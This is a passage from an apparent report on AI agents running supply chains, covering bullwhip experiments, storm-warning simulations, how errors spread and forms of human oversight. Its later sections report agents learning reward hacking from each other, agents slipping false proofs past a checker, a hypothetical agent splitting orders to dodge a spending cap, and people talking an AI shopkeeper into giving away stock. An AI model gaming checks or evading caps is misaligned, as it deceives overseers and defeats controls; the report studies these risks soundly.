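Amar also reran games with the same settings and the same customer demand. These are Luna's ratios in the games with the fire, where no calls failed in either run:

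| Demand pattern | Factory, run 1 | Factory, run 2 | Supplier, run 1 | Supplier, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 88.6 | 132.6 | 8.0 | 134.2 |
| Second | 6.9 | 113.4 | 6.6 | 94.2 |
| Third | 83.1 | 52.2 | 94.2 | 28.0 |

The supplier's ratio in the first row grew 17-fold although the game had not changed. This variation also undermined Amar's conclusion about the fire. The fire seemed to multiply Luna's factory ratio by about six in the second round but made almost no difference in the first, although failed calls had affected some of the games without a fire.

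MANGO Arena is a small pilot study with three demand patterns, one set of instructions and models set to low reasoning effort, so its precise ratios mean little. The two models that Amar reran amplified demand more than the pass-it-on rule at every stage in both rounds, which makes that finding more reliable.

### A good formula may be a harder opponent

Long and colleagues compared their agents with people but not with the kind of formula many companies already use. In Sterman's 1987 experiment, teams' costs were about ten times what they would have been under a simple ordering rule. If the same ratio held for the Georgia Tech students, the rule would cost about $320 over 20 weeks. That is half as much as the best agents, which themselves cost 80 percent less than the students. The two games differ in length and delays, so this is only a rough estimate.

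Jiang and colleagues did include a rule that tracks recent demand. It produced no significant bullwhip effect, whereas all their teams of agents produced one. They also report that agents' orders varied far less than people's, but a few extreme games again distort the human average. The median variance was 12 to 23 for the agents, compared with 20 and 31 for the two groups of people.

Single-product ordering provides the clearest comparison with a formula. The best method that Baek and colleagues tested, a language model that could overrule a simple formula, scored 0.538. In *SabreAgent*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a program built at JD.com on the same problems, and it scored 0.631. The program forecasts demand, simulates how stock will change as earlier orders arrive, and uses the simulation to set the next order. It doesn't use a language model while it runs.

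Even a fixed stock target for each product scored 0.589, more than any of the ten methods Baek and colleagues had tested. Liu and colleagues chose each target with hindsight, which no company can do, but the result still suggests that the models lost a lot by adjusting their orders every week. Delivery delays were the main problem, since most of the methods that used a language model beat the fixed target when goods arrived immediately.

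Liu and colleagues did use a language model beforehand to estimate seasonal patterns from product descriptions such as "winter coat" and to suggest ordering rules, which they tested on simulated data. These additions raised the score only slightly, from about 0.618. The team had also seen some summary results from the test while designing the program, which may have inflated its score a little.

They then let a language model adjust the program's orders on 124 of the problems. This made results worse for real products with long, fixed delays, but better for real products whose orders sometimes never arrived. That fits Baek and colleagues' finding that language models are most useful when something unexpected happens.

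### What carries over to a company

The beer game can't support Long and colleagues' claim to have the first evidence that AI can handle the "cross-functional complexity" that managers face every day. Its players are four separate companies doing the same job, and none of them chooses a supplier, negotiates a price or books a truck. Departments in one company do different jobs, often on the same order, and they can share one record of stock and sales, so they don't have to infer customer demand from each other's orders.

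In both settings, an agent that waits two weeks for an order can overreact in the meantime, whichever department it works for. The retailer is the closest match to a single company's buying agent, and its orders varied least between runs. A company with one warehouse may therefore notice little instability itself while causing a lot for its suppliers. The results apply more directly to a retail chain that supplies its shops through regional warehouses and a national depot, because it has several stages of its own.

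It may matter less that the human players were undergraduates, because logistics professionals did almost as badly as students in Croson and Donohue's version of the game. But professionals at work can consult software and phone suppliers, which beer game players can't do. Baek and colleagues came closer to those working conditions in a classroom experiment with 69 participants. People who saw a formula's recommendation before ordering scored 0.466, and a language model given the same recommendation scored 0.482, a difference smaller than the margin of error on the human score.

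So far, agents have shown a large advantage over people when the people had no formula to help them. Newer and larger models may do better than those in these experiments. A company can check this before it lets an agent place orders, by having the agent replay the same past weeks many times and comparing the results with those of its current ordering rule. Three replays would be too few, because with a spread of 45 percent, like GPT-5 mini's, their average has a standard error of 26 percent. With 30 replays, the standard error falls to about 8 percent.

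## How do AI agents react to a warning that may prove false?

Replaying past weeks tests an agent on events that happened, but companies also want agents to act on events that might happen, and vendors promote this as a main benefit. Resilinc, which sells supply chain risk software, wants customers to "act before disruption impacts their business", its chief executive says in Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Resilinc Launches Agentic AI for Supply Chain Risk*. *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, 2026) describes agents that detect a disruption and carry out a coordinated response in minutes instead of days. Metzger works for SAP, but the article accepts that more autonomy doesn't automatically make a supply chain more resilient.

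Acting early often means spending money before anyone knows whether the disruption will happen. Joo and colleagues tested this in a simulation with a typhoon warning. On average, the warning raised costs in every supply chain that language-model agents ran.

### The storm and the port

An overseas factory supplies an importer through a port, the importer supplies a wholesaler, and the wholesaler supplies a retailer. This is the chain used earlier to explain the order-up-to policy, with average demand of 4 units a day and four days between order and delivery. Each unit in stock costs 0.5 a day, and each unit owed to a customer costs 1.

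The storm follows data on ship arrivals at 136 ports during 240 tropical storms. When a storm passed within 400 km of a port, traffic fell sharply in 46 percent of cases, which Joo and colleagues rounded up to an even chance. The simulated storm unfolds as follows:

- On day 11, all four firms receive a warning that the port has a 50 percent chance of closing for about three days.
- On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70 percent or lowers it to 30 percent.
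- On day 16, the port authority announces its decision.
- If the port closes, nothing passes through from day 17 to day 19. After that it releases at most 5 units a day until the queue clears, around day 31.

These probabilities are accurate, so the port closes 70 percent of the time after the higher update. But only orders placed by day 12 can get through the port before it closes, so the update comes too late for the importer to build up stock. The importer can use it only to decide whether to stop buying extra.

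Joo and colleagues tested two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In each chain, one model ran all four firms as separate agents, and each agent's goal was to minimise the whole chain's cost. Each chain faced ten patterns of customer demand, with and without warnings. The software reused an agent's answer whenever a prompt was repeated exactly, so the runs with and without warnings were identical until the first warning arrived. After that, some of the difference between them could be ordinary variation between runs.

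### How much extra stock is worth ordering?

A three-day closure costs the importer 3 × 4 = 12 units of supply. A simple response to a warning is to hold the expected loss as extra stock:

probability × days closed × daily demand = 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units

The buffer rises to 8.4 units if the updated probability is 70 percent and falls to 3.6 if it is 30 percent. Only the importer needs the buffer, because the wholesaler and retailer can keep receiving goods as long as the importer has stock.

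To judge a response, Joo and colleagues calculate the value of the warning:

V = average cost without the warning − average cost with it

Both averages include the cases where the port closes and where it stays open, weighted by how likely each is. A decision-maker who can't use a warning profitably can ignore it, which makes V zero. So V is negative only if the decision-maker reacts badly, by ordering too much, too late or in the wrong place. In a chain of separate firms, though, ignoring the warning makes V zero only if every firm ignores it, because an importer that doesn't react can still run out of stock if its customers order more.

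Joo and colleagues first tested the warnings with fixed order-up-to rules on 1,000 demand patterns. A 6-unit buffer at the importer had a value of −0.9, slightly worse than doing nothing. A 3-unit buffer did best, with a value of 6.3.

The half-size buffer saved more overall than the full buffer, even when the port closed. After a 70 percent update and a closure, the full buffer cut the cost of unfilled orders by 41.9. But it added 16.0 in storage costs and 13.4 in costs at the factory, which couldn't fill the sudden extra orders at once. The net saving was 12.5, compared with 16.5 for the half-size buffer. The half-size buffer also wasted less money when the port stayed open.

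The best buffer saved only about 1 percent of the chain's average cost, while one four times the reference size lost 110.9. Joo and colleagues repeated these runs in eight other settings, including slower port recovery and a higher cost for unfilled orders. The best buffer was always a quarter or half the reference size.

When all four firms held the full buffer, the value of the warning fell to −62.8 because of delays in the chain. The retailer and wholesaler each want 6 more units, so the importer receives orders for 12 extra units before the port closes. Its own 6 extra units can arrive in time, but replacements for those 12 cannot, so it enters the closure at least 6 units worse off than if nobody had received a warning. In the runs with a 70 percent update and a closure, the retailer's unfilled orders fell by 42 percent, but the importer's rose by 36 percent.

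### What the agents ordered

This table shows extra orders as a multiple of what the chain orders when only the importer holds the reference buffer. The lower figure is for the 70 percent update and the higher for the 30 percent update.

| Model | Extra orders | Rise in average cost | Demand patterns where cost rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 to 1.1 times | 17 (3%) | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 to 2.3 times | 26 (4%) | 7 of 10 |
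| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 to 3.9 times | 62 (7%) | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 to 2.7 times | 169 (16%) | 10 of 10 |

The warning significantly raised costs for the two Claude chains, Opus and Sonnet, but the increase was not statistically significant for the two GPT chains, Terra and Sol. Ten demand patterns are too few to detect a small effect, and even the best fixed rule's gain on them was too small to distinguish from zero. For the GPT chains, the experiment therefore shows only that the warning had no clear benefit, although Sol did significantly worse than the best fixed rule.

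False alarms account for only part of the loss. Even when the port closed, no chain's costs measurably fell, and closures accounted for more than half of the loss in both Claude chains.

The agents bought most of their extra stock under the first warning and couldn't cancel those orders. When the update lowered the risk to 30 percent, the reference rule ordered less than usual to use up part of its buffer. Terra went back to roughly normal orders, while the Sonnet chain still ordered 5.4 units more than usual that day.

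The agents may have over-ordered partly because they made a new decision every day. On day 11, the Sonnet retailer explained that the possible closure justified ordering slightly above average demand "to build a small buffer". An order-up-to rule adds its buffer once and then returns to normal orders, but an agent that orders a little extra each day keeps adding to the buffer, and here four firms did so at once. Joo and colleagues cite an earlier test in which models read hurricane forecasts and often chose too low an alert level for a port. Those models gave single answers, so agents may overreact mainly when they can act repeatedly.

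Sonnet lost far more than its extra orders can explain. Fixed rules that ordered the same extra amount during the warning lost only 23 to 37. Sonnet placed most of its extra orders too late to get through the port, and it kept ordering more during the closure, when the other models cut back. After a 70 percent update and a closure, its importer's unfilled orders tripled.

Sonnet also gave goods already on order at most 27 percent of the weight it gave to stock in hand, compared with 47 to 90 percent for the other models. This could explain why it kept ordering, but the link is uncertain because only one of the four models behaved this way. The prompt listed stock, unfilled orders and goods on the way separately. Giving the agent a single total would be an easy way to test the explanation.

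Much of this would not have shown up in a trial without a typhoon, where orders in all four chains varied less than customer demand. The Sonnet chain already cost 77 percent more than the order-up-to rule in those conditions, but its orders looked steady. The order-up-to rule would have been cheaper than any of the agents during the typhoon too. It does not use the warning, and its cost averaged about 621 on the ten demand patterns, compared with about 642 for the Terra chain without a warning and 659 with one.

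### Early alerts in a simulated drug market

*ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies warnings in a market where the participants have different interests. Language-model agents play the US drug regulator, two to ten manufacturers, and one group of hospitals that buys the drug. In each three-month period, every manufacturer has a 5 percent chance of temporarily losing a fifth of its capacity. Manufacturers can't see each other's problems, and the buyer sees how much arrives but not how long a disruption will last. Manufacturers then decide whether to add capacity, and the buyer decides how much to order beyond what patients need.

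Cui and colleagues compared a regulator that announces only confirmed shortages with one that also warns of possible ones. Early warnings raised the buyer's average stockpiling from 7.7 to 16.9 percent, but total supply hardly changed. Manufacturers were reluctant to invest because they didn't know whether the demand would last.

The buyer's reaction was reasonable given its costs. Going without a unit that a patient needs costs 1.1, while keeping a spare unit costs 0.1 per period. Under the simple stock formula used earlier for late orders, the buyer should hold enough stock for a 92 percent chance (1.1 / 1.2) of covering demand. The same formula gives 67 percent for the typhoon chain, where spare stock costs more relative to a shortage. A buyer that more than doubles its stockpile is therefore not necessarily panicking, even if doing so does nothing to increase supply.

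Cui and colleagues conclude that early warnings make shortages harder to resolve, but their evidence for this is weaker. The simulation counts the buyer's unfilled stockpiling orders as part of the shortage, even if every patient gets the drug. It also has only one buyer, so no hospital can leave another without supplies. The comparison used 40 past cases that the simulation reproduced poorly. On average, the simulated shortages ended about 35 percent sooner than the real ones.

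Real regulators face the same trade-off. Early notice can trigger hoarding by hospitals, pharmacies and patients, according to *State of the European Union’s early notification obligation for drug shortages*, and Finland has occasionally limited excessive buying by wholesalers and pharmacies. But early notice also gives authorities time to import substitutes, move patients gradually to other treatments and save existing stock for those with no alternative. The typhoon agents, by contrast, could only change the size of an order.

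### Would one system avoid the duplicate buffers?

Companies could give their agents better conditions than Joo and colleagues did. The typhoon agents ran at low reasoning effort, couldn't see each other's stock and had no spending cap like the one that reduced panic buying in the beer game.

A cross-functional system might avoid the duplicate buffers. Suppose the importer, wholesaler and retailer were one company's port warehouse, regional depot and shops. A system that planned for all three could keep one buffer at the port warehouse instead of one at each site. Departments can duplicate a buffer too. Planning might raise the stock target because of the storm while procurement buys ahead for the same reason, and the company would pay twice for protection against one closure.

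This advantage is plausible but untested. The closest experiments gave separate agents more information but no warning that might prove false, and their results conflict. As described earlier, Long and colleagues disagree with Jiang and colleagues about whether sharing stock data steadies orders. In Jiang and colleagues' game, total cost was also lowest when strong models held all four roles and could see every firm's stock. In Amar's simulation, agents could post to a message board that every firm could read, and most of their posts shared orders, stock levels or forecasts. The agents still amplified the swings in demand, but the board may have helped somewhat, since Amar didn't run the game without it.

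A single agent with more time to think doesn't always make good stock decisions either. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), one agent managed 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. It bought stock for a shared warehouse, set prices and paid for each visit to refill a machine. *AutoVend* tested five models, including Sonnet 5.5, at their highest reasoning effort, and four did worse than a fixed stock rule. *AutoVend* didn't test false warnings, but its agents also had trouble managing stock they had already committed to buying.

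A joint system could also put the buffer in the right place but make it too big. When fixed rules ordered as much extra stock as the Opus chain did, they lost between 42 and 73, whether they held the stock at the importer or spread it across all four firms. As with the delayed shipment, it would be safer to have the language model extract the probability and expected length of the closure, and use a formula to set the quantity. The company would have to test the formula on false alarms as well as real closures, because even the obvious buffer of 6 units was too large in this chain.

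Letting the system arrange transport could help more than improving its order quantities. Real ocean shipments often take weeks, so goods ordered after a seven-day warning would usually arrive too late. A system that also handles logistics could reserve space on a flight or a route through another port, and cancel it if the storm turns away. If the cancellation fee is small, the company would pay only that after a false alarm, instead of holding weeks of surplus stock.

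## How does an error spread from one function to the others, and to other companies?

An agent that overreacts to a storm warning orders too much of one product. The error can spread further when planning, procurement and logistics agents act on each other's output. A wrong number leads to a purchase order, then a truck booking, then a warehouse reservation, and each step is correct given the one before it.

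Nobody appears to have published a case that follows one error through all three functions of an AI-run supply chain. The evidence for each route comes from smaller or different settings:

| Route | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Every agent reads the same wrong record | Real miscounts by an AI tool, but no published chain of wrong orders |
| Agents undo each other's work | Seen among coding agents, conjecture for supply chains |
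| Orders get counted as new demand | Documented at Cisco, before AI agents |
| An outage looks like a decision to do nothing | Seen in a simulation, possibly in one café |
| Misleading messages steer an agent | Documented with customers, conjecture for supplier documents |
| Agents copy each other's rule-breaking | Shown in coding experiments, conjecture for supply chains |
| Many companies' agents choose alike | Shown in a freight simulation, not yet in a real market |

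### One wrong record, three wrong decisions

Suppose a company needs 1,000 printer cartridges. The supplier sells them in packs of 12, but the company's product record treats a pack as a single unit. The planning agent calculates the quantity correctly, but the buying agent orders 1,000 packs, or 12,000 cartridges. If a pallet holds 50 packs, the logistics agent books transport and warehouse space for 20 pallets instead of two.

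The mistake may go unnoticed at delivery. If warehouse staff scan each pack of 12 as one unit, the system records 1,000 units received, which matches the order. Once the company has used 1,000 cartridges, the system shows no stock and orders another 1,000 packs, even though 11,000 cartridges are still in the warehouse.

Separate departments have a chance of stopping this because their staff know things that aren't in the record. A buyer may remember that the usual order is 84 packs, and a warehouse supervisor may ask why 20 pallets of cartridges are coming. If three people check an order independently and each misses 20 percent of errors, together they miss

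0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8 percent. Out of 1,000 errors, 8 get through. Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 errors are in a record that all three checks rely on, so that all three miss them. The checks still catch nearly all of the other 900, but about 107 errors get through in total, 13 times as many as before.

Agents are often designed to depend on each other's outputs. In *Flowr*, the ordering agent calculates quantities from one agent's stock signals and another's demand forecasts. A person approves the orders, but can catch a wrong stock count only by comparing the order quantity with something else, such as last month's order.

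Starbucks has had trouble with automated inventory counts, where such an error can start. It used an AI app to count ingredients such as milk and syrup but dropped it after nine months, Fortune (2026) reported in May. Reuters had reported that the app sometimes miscounted or mislabelled items, and Starbucks did not comment on that report, according to Supply Chain Dive. It is unclear whether any wrong orders followed.

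The best defence is a check that uses information from outside the shared record. If a cartridge costs $2, the company expects a bill of $2,000, but the supplier's confirmation will show $24,000. A $5,000 spending cap would block the order, provided the software checks the supplier's total instead of multiplying the quantity by its own recorded price. The company could also hold any order several times larger than usual. Someone has to maintain the second source of data, though, and correct but unusual orders will wait for review, often during a real surge in demand, when delays do the most harm.

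### A second agent with the same blind spots

Checks can also lose their independence because the checking agents run on the same model. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that the company set up in its San Francisco office in 2025 with help from Andon Labs, an AI testing company. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. Its worst loss came from buying many metal cubes and selling them below cost. Anthropic warned that if many businesses used agents based on similar models, those agents might fail for similar reasons.

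The second phase tested something close to this. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the company upgraded the shopkeeper and added a supervising "CEO" agent that ran on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance, neither agent objected. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

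Anthropic concluded that the supervisor hadn't helped much and might have made things worse. The supervisor's effect is hard to isolate because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period. Making the shopkeeper look up prices and delivery times before it answered a customer did seem to help. This brought in outside information, but it also led to higher prices and longer quoted waits.

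### What AI-run shops have bought

Andon Labs has since given agents whole shops to run. At its café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until staff explained that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches, according to Andon Labs' account, which Willison (2026) quotes. Staff put its strangest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves, on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the agent also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports over-ordering at another Andon Labs shop, in San Francisco.

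The egg order is a cross-functional failure, because the agent bought ingredients without accounting for what the kitchen could cook. The ten deliveries are another, since each order may have looked reasonable until someone added up the delivery fees. In both cases the damage was small, and staff could see the eggs and napkins as soon as they arrived. At a large company, the surplus might go to a warehouse where nobody knows what the goods are for.

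The cause of an error can also be hard to find afterwards. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes a tech investor's shopping agent that added 72 eggs to an online grocery cart, although eggs weren't on his list. He checked out without noticing, and the agent could find no note explaining its choice. A company can require its software to save the data and stated reason behind every order. This won't prevent a bad purchase, but it lets the company find other orders based on the same data.

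These cases show that agents have made bad purchases of real goods, but not how often this happens, and reporters are drawn to funny mistakes. The agents have also improved. Andon Labs' co-founder told Fortune (2026) that within a year the vending machine was doing so well that he didn't think humans could do much better. He sells this kind of testing and gave no comparison with a human shopkeeper, but Anthropic also reported that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared by the end of the second phase.

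### Agents that undo each other's work

A planning agent with a target for lower stock postpones a delivery of 1,000 parts. A logistics agent responsible for keeping the line running then predicts a shortage and flies in 1,000 parts at $6 each. This raises stock above the planning agent's target, so the planning agent postpones the next delivery too. Both agents meet their targets, but each round costs the company $6,000.

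Mieczkowski and colleagues found a similar problem in self-organised programming teams, where agents overwrote each other's files. The loop is still conjecture for buying and freight agents, although human departments with conflicting targets can produce it.

A company can prevent it by letting only one agent at a time change the plan for a given item, while the others send requests. But if the agent in charge is slow or stuck, an urgent flight has to wait, so the company needs a time limit after which another agent or a person can take over.

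### Orders that come back as demand

An agent can also mistake the company's own orders for customer demand. Suppose shops sell D units a week, and the forecasting software wrongly counts a share f of last week's restocking order as new sales. If the system orders whatever it thinks customers want, then

this week's order = D + f × last week's order

and the order settles at D / (1 − f). With sales of 100 units and f = 0.2, the company orders 125 units every week and builds up 25 surplus units each time. With f = 0.5 it orders 200. If it counts the whole order, orders grow by 100 units a week without limit.

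Labelling every internal order with its origin solves this, because the forecast can then leave those orders out. Every connected system has to keep the label, which may mean changing old software. Labelling also doesn't help with duplicates that come from other companies.

Such duplicate orders contributed to one of the best-known inventory losses of the dotcom crash. Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, couldn't get enough parts in 2000, and by October it had a $3.8 billion order backlog. Customers and resellers tired of waiting had ordered the same equipment from several distributors. MHL News reports that Cisco had real-time data on its orders but counted these duplicates as real demand. It hired workers, stockpiled parts and helped its manufacturers buy more of them. When demand fell, customers cancelled their duplicates and the backlog vanished.

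Orders to Cisco's suppliers continued after customers' orders had begun to fall, and its stock of raw parts grew by more than 300 percent in one quarter, according to strategy+business' *Why Cisco Fell*. Published figures for Cisco's 2001 write-off range from $2.2 billion to the $2.5 billion reported by the Los Angeles Times (2001), and the company itself could at first give the total only to within $300 million.

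SupplyChainBrain's *Risky Business at Cisco Systems* blames forecasting software that assumed growth, but people, not the software, relied on those forecasts to commit Cisco to purchases from its suppliers. Duplicate orders don't explain the whole loss, because Cisco's sales also fell by 30 percent.

Erica Plambeck of Stanford argues that the loss would have been much smaller if managers had recognised the double orders. In her model with Mor Armony, which has one manufacturer and two distributors, the manufacturer first overestimates demand because it counts the duplicates as real orders. When customers cancel their spare orders, it assumes they were tired of waiting and builds extra capacity to serve customers faster. In one example, it ended up with 20 percent too much capacity. Plambeck calls the model stylised, and duplicates would be harder to estimate in a market with many distributors.

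AI agents could make double ordering more common because they can contact ten suppliers as easily as one. But they could also cancel the duplicate orders within minutes of the first confirmation, leaving less time for them to distort a forecast. There is no data on which effect would be larger.

### When an outage looks like a decision

In Amar's simulation, the software recorded agents' failed calls as orders of zero. In a company, other agents would act on those zeros. Suppose the buying agent crashes overnight. The logistics agent finds no orders and cancels the next day's truck, and the warehouse agent cancels the evening shift. When the buying agent restarts in the morning and places the order, the company has no truck to collect the goods and nobody to unload them.

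PC Gamer reports that the Stockholm café sometimes had no sandwiches because its agent hadn't ordered bread. It isn't clear whether the agent tried to order bread and failed, left it out by mistake or chose not to order it, and staff couldn't tell from the empty shelf either.

The remedy is to make the agent report when it decides to order nothing. If neither an order nor that report arrives by a set time, the software raises an alarm, tells the other agents that the decision is missing and uses the ordinary reorder rule. This is one of the cheaper defences, but someone has to keep the reorder rule up to date even though the company rarely uses it.

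### Messages that steer an agent

A language model receives both its instructions and suppliers' emails, contracts and invoices as text. It may not distinguish between the two, so wording in a document can change what the agent does. Any resulting error spreads when that agent updates a shared record, because the other agents then treat the update as the company's own information.

The cases documented so far involve customers. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's AI shopkeeper moved to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, journalists talked it into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. At Anthropic, an employee claimed without evidence that an entire part of the organisation had voted for a certain name for the CEO agent. The shopkeeper accepted the claim and ended up announcing that a human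 employee had become CEO.

These people were testing the agent, often for fun, and they used ordinary conversation. A dishonest supplier would have more to gain, but might also be sued and lose a customer. Instructions hidden in supplier documents are a plausible risk for purchasing agents, though none of these cases involved this kind of attack.

A company can separate the reading of supplier messages from buying. One model reads each message and can only fill in fixed fields, such as the delivery date and quantity. Ordinary software then compares these with the order, and any change to a price or bank account needs confirmation through contact details already on file. The company loses some of the benefit of using a language model, because an offer to send half the goods early may not fit any field. A false delivery date would still get through because it fits the date field.

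### Agents that learn to cheat from each other

An agent can also pick up bad behaviour from other agents' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, studied reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. All the experiments involved programming rather than supply chains.

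Each agent had to solve a coding problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Under the instructions, agents could not write code just to pass particular tests and had to report a task they couldn't complete. Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work.

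Rejecting the cheat only partly stopped it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may take acceptance as permission, and that the record also shows them a method that works. The second explanation would explain why rejected cheats still spread.

After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record hadn't yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82 percent if the record had already marked it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, but warnings kept it to 12 percent.

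These percentages may not apply to other systems. About 80 percent of the agents used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating also faded in some conditions. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39 percent cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent without the earlier exposure. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

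The same thing happened in a shared library that 100 Google DeepMind agents used for mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to get false proofs past the checker, and the platform automatically saved every accepted proof to the library, where other agents looked for techniques, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

A purchasing agent with a spending cap of $10,000 per order could split an $18,000 purchase in two. If the payment software accepted both orders, the shared log would record a success, and other agents that consult the log for examples might split their orders too. Nobody has tested this, but like the coding experiments, it involves a rule, a check that doesn't fully enforce the rule, and a visible record of what passed.

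Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For purchases, a company could keep new orders out of the agents' shared examples until the goods have arrived and an audit has found no broken rules. This would also make the agents wait weeks to learn from each other's good ideas.

### Many companies, one favourite carrier

An agent's decision can also cause trouble for other companies when their agents make the same decision. Gieger and Metzger warn that organisations with similar data and optimisation logic could amplify demand for the same suppliers, transport capacity or stock. They give no data to support this, but a freight simulation has tested part of the idea.

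Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, had 50 language-model agents book trucks from 20 carriers every day for 30 days. Each agent received the carriers' prices, ratings and sizes and ranked its top three. If the first choice was full, the load went to the second and then the third. The carriers' combined capacity was 30 percent above expected demand, which was enough if the agents spread their bookings across carriers.

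On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run, although it could carry only a few loads. When agents using OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models faced the same carriers, all three groups favoured the same carrier.

The problem then partly corrected itself as full carriers turned loads away and raised their prices, and agents tried cheaper carriers with few or no ratings. The top three carriers' share of first choices fell from 79 percent to about 42 percent, compared with 18 percent if agents had chosen at random. But the average price rose by about 80 percent, and shippers' net benefit halved.

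Showing each carrier's remaining capacity reduced the concentration by about a third and doubled shippers' net benefit. Mixing the three companies' models made no clear difference, which suggests that using different AI suppliers may not keep companies from acting alike.

When every shipper ranked the 20 carriers by the same fixed formula, shippers found trucks for only 23 percent of loads, compared with around 90 percent when language-model agents chose. The agents at least had different priorities, such as low cost or reliability. Companies that replace a language model's judgement with the same commercial optimiser and settings could therefore make the rush for the same carriers worse.

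Ezaki and colleagues call the first-day rush an upper bound, because all 50 agents had nearly identical instructions. Real companies have different contracts, software and customers. They also have a reason not to make the same choice as their competitors. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that shared algorithms don't inevitably lead to disaster. It gives the example of drug companies, which wouldn't all pursue the same compound on an algorithm's advice, because only one of them could patent it.

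However, language models may be bad at acting on a reason to choose differently from one another. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) points to their limited ability to randomise. In its experiments, as Ezaki and colleagues summarise them, language models kept making similar choices even when the rewards favoured different ones, while people's choices diverged.

The same rush could happen when a supplier fails. If the plant's shipment is late, other customers may be short of the same part, and their agents could all contact the same second supplier within minutes. A company can protect itself by reserving capacity in advance, but it pays for that capacity whether or not it needs it. Suppliers and carriers could help by publishing how much capacity they have left. They may be reluctant, because a customer who sees that a truck is nearly empty will ask for a lower price.

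## What do people decide when they oversee campaigns or exceptions instead of steps?

A person has to set and respond to spending caps, holds on unusual orders and alarms for missing decisions, but has no time to review every decision when a system makes thousands a day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people can't approve every action in a long chain of work, and recommends that they make decisions at points chosen by how risky and reversible an action is. A company has roughly five such points to choose from.

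| Form of oversight | What the person sees | When they can still stop something | What they no longer see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | One proposed action, such as a purchase order | Before every action | How the steps add up |
| Approving a plan | All the intended steps for one problem | Before the first step | Changes the system makes along the way |
| Approving a campaign | The goal, the limits and an estimate of the result | Before launch, or later by halting the campaign | Individual suppliers, prices and messages |
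| Handling exceptions | Cases that a rule or the system sends them | While the case is on hold | Everything that stays within the limits |
| Auditing afterwards | Records of finished actions | Too late for those actions, but in time for similar ones | Anything missing from the records |

Even when people approve every step, they can miss duplication. In the delayed-shipment example, two managers could each approve a sensible request and still cover the same six days twice.

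People also tend to stop approving each step. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions and do so more often with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Automatic approval is less risky in programming than it would be in purchasing, because a programmer can usually restore the old code.

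### In the loop, on the loop

A person is "in the loop" if the work stops until they answer, and "on the loop" if it continues unless they step in. Someone who approves a campaign is in the loop once, at launch, and on the loop afterwards, while someone who handles exceptions is in the loop only for those cases.

Companies don't always use the terms this way. Supply Chain Management Review's *From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (2026) describes a consumer goods manufacturer whose agents detected rising demand in one region, predicted a shortage within 14 days and recommended moving 1,000 units from another warehouse. The article calls this "on the loop", but the agents only determined when planners should look at the problem. Planners still decided what to do about it, and had to approve and carry out the transfer.

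A more detailed scale comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Its five levels describe the user's role:

1. An operator plans the work, and the agent helps when asked.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and can take over the agent's tasks.
3. A consultant comments on the agent's plan but can't take over directly.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
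5. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The word "approver" is easy to misread. A buyer who approves every purchase order is close to level 1, because the agent does nothing without them. Approving a plan fits level 2 or 3, depending on whether the person can edit it directly. Overseeing a campaign and handling its exceptions is level 4, and only auditing is level 5.

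The scale doesn't measure how much each approval covers. An agent that buys one box of gloves and an agent that negotiates with 1,000 suppliers can both be at level 4. Feng and colleagues treat an agent's reach as a separate matter. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) gives reach its own scale and also points out that a person's approval has no effect on whether an action can be undone.

### Walmart's negotiating campaigns

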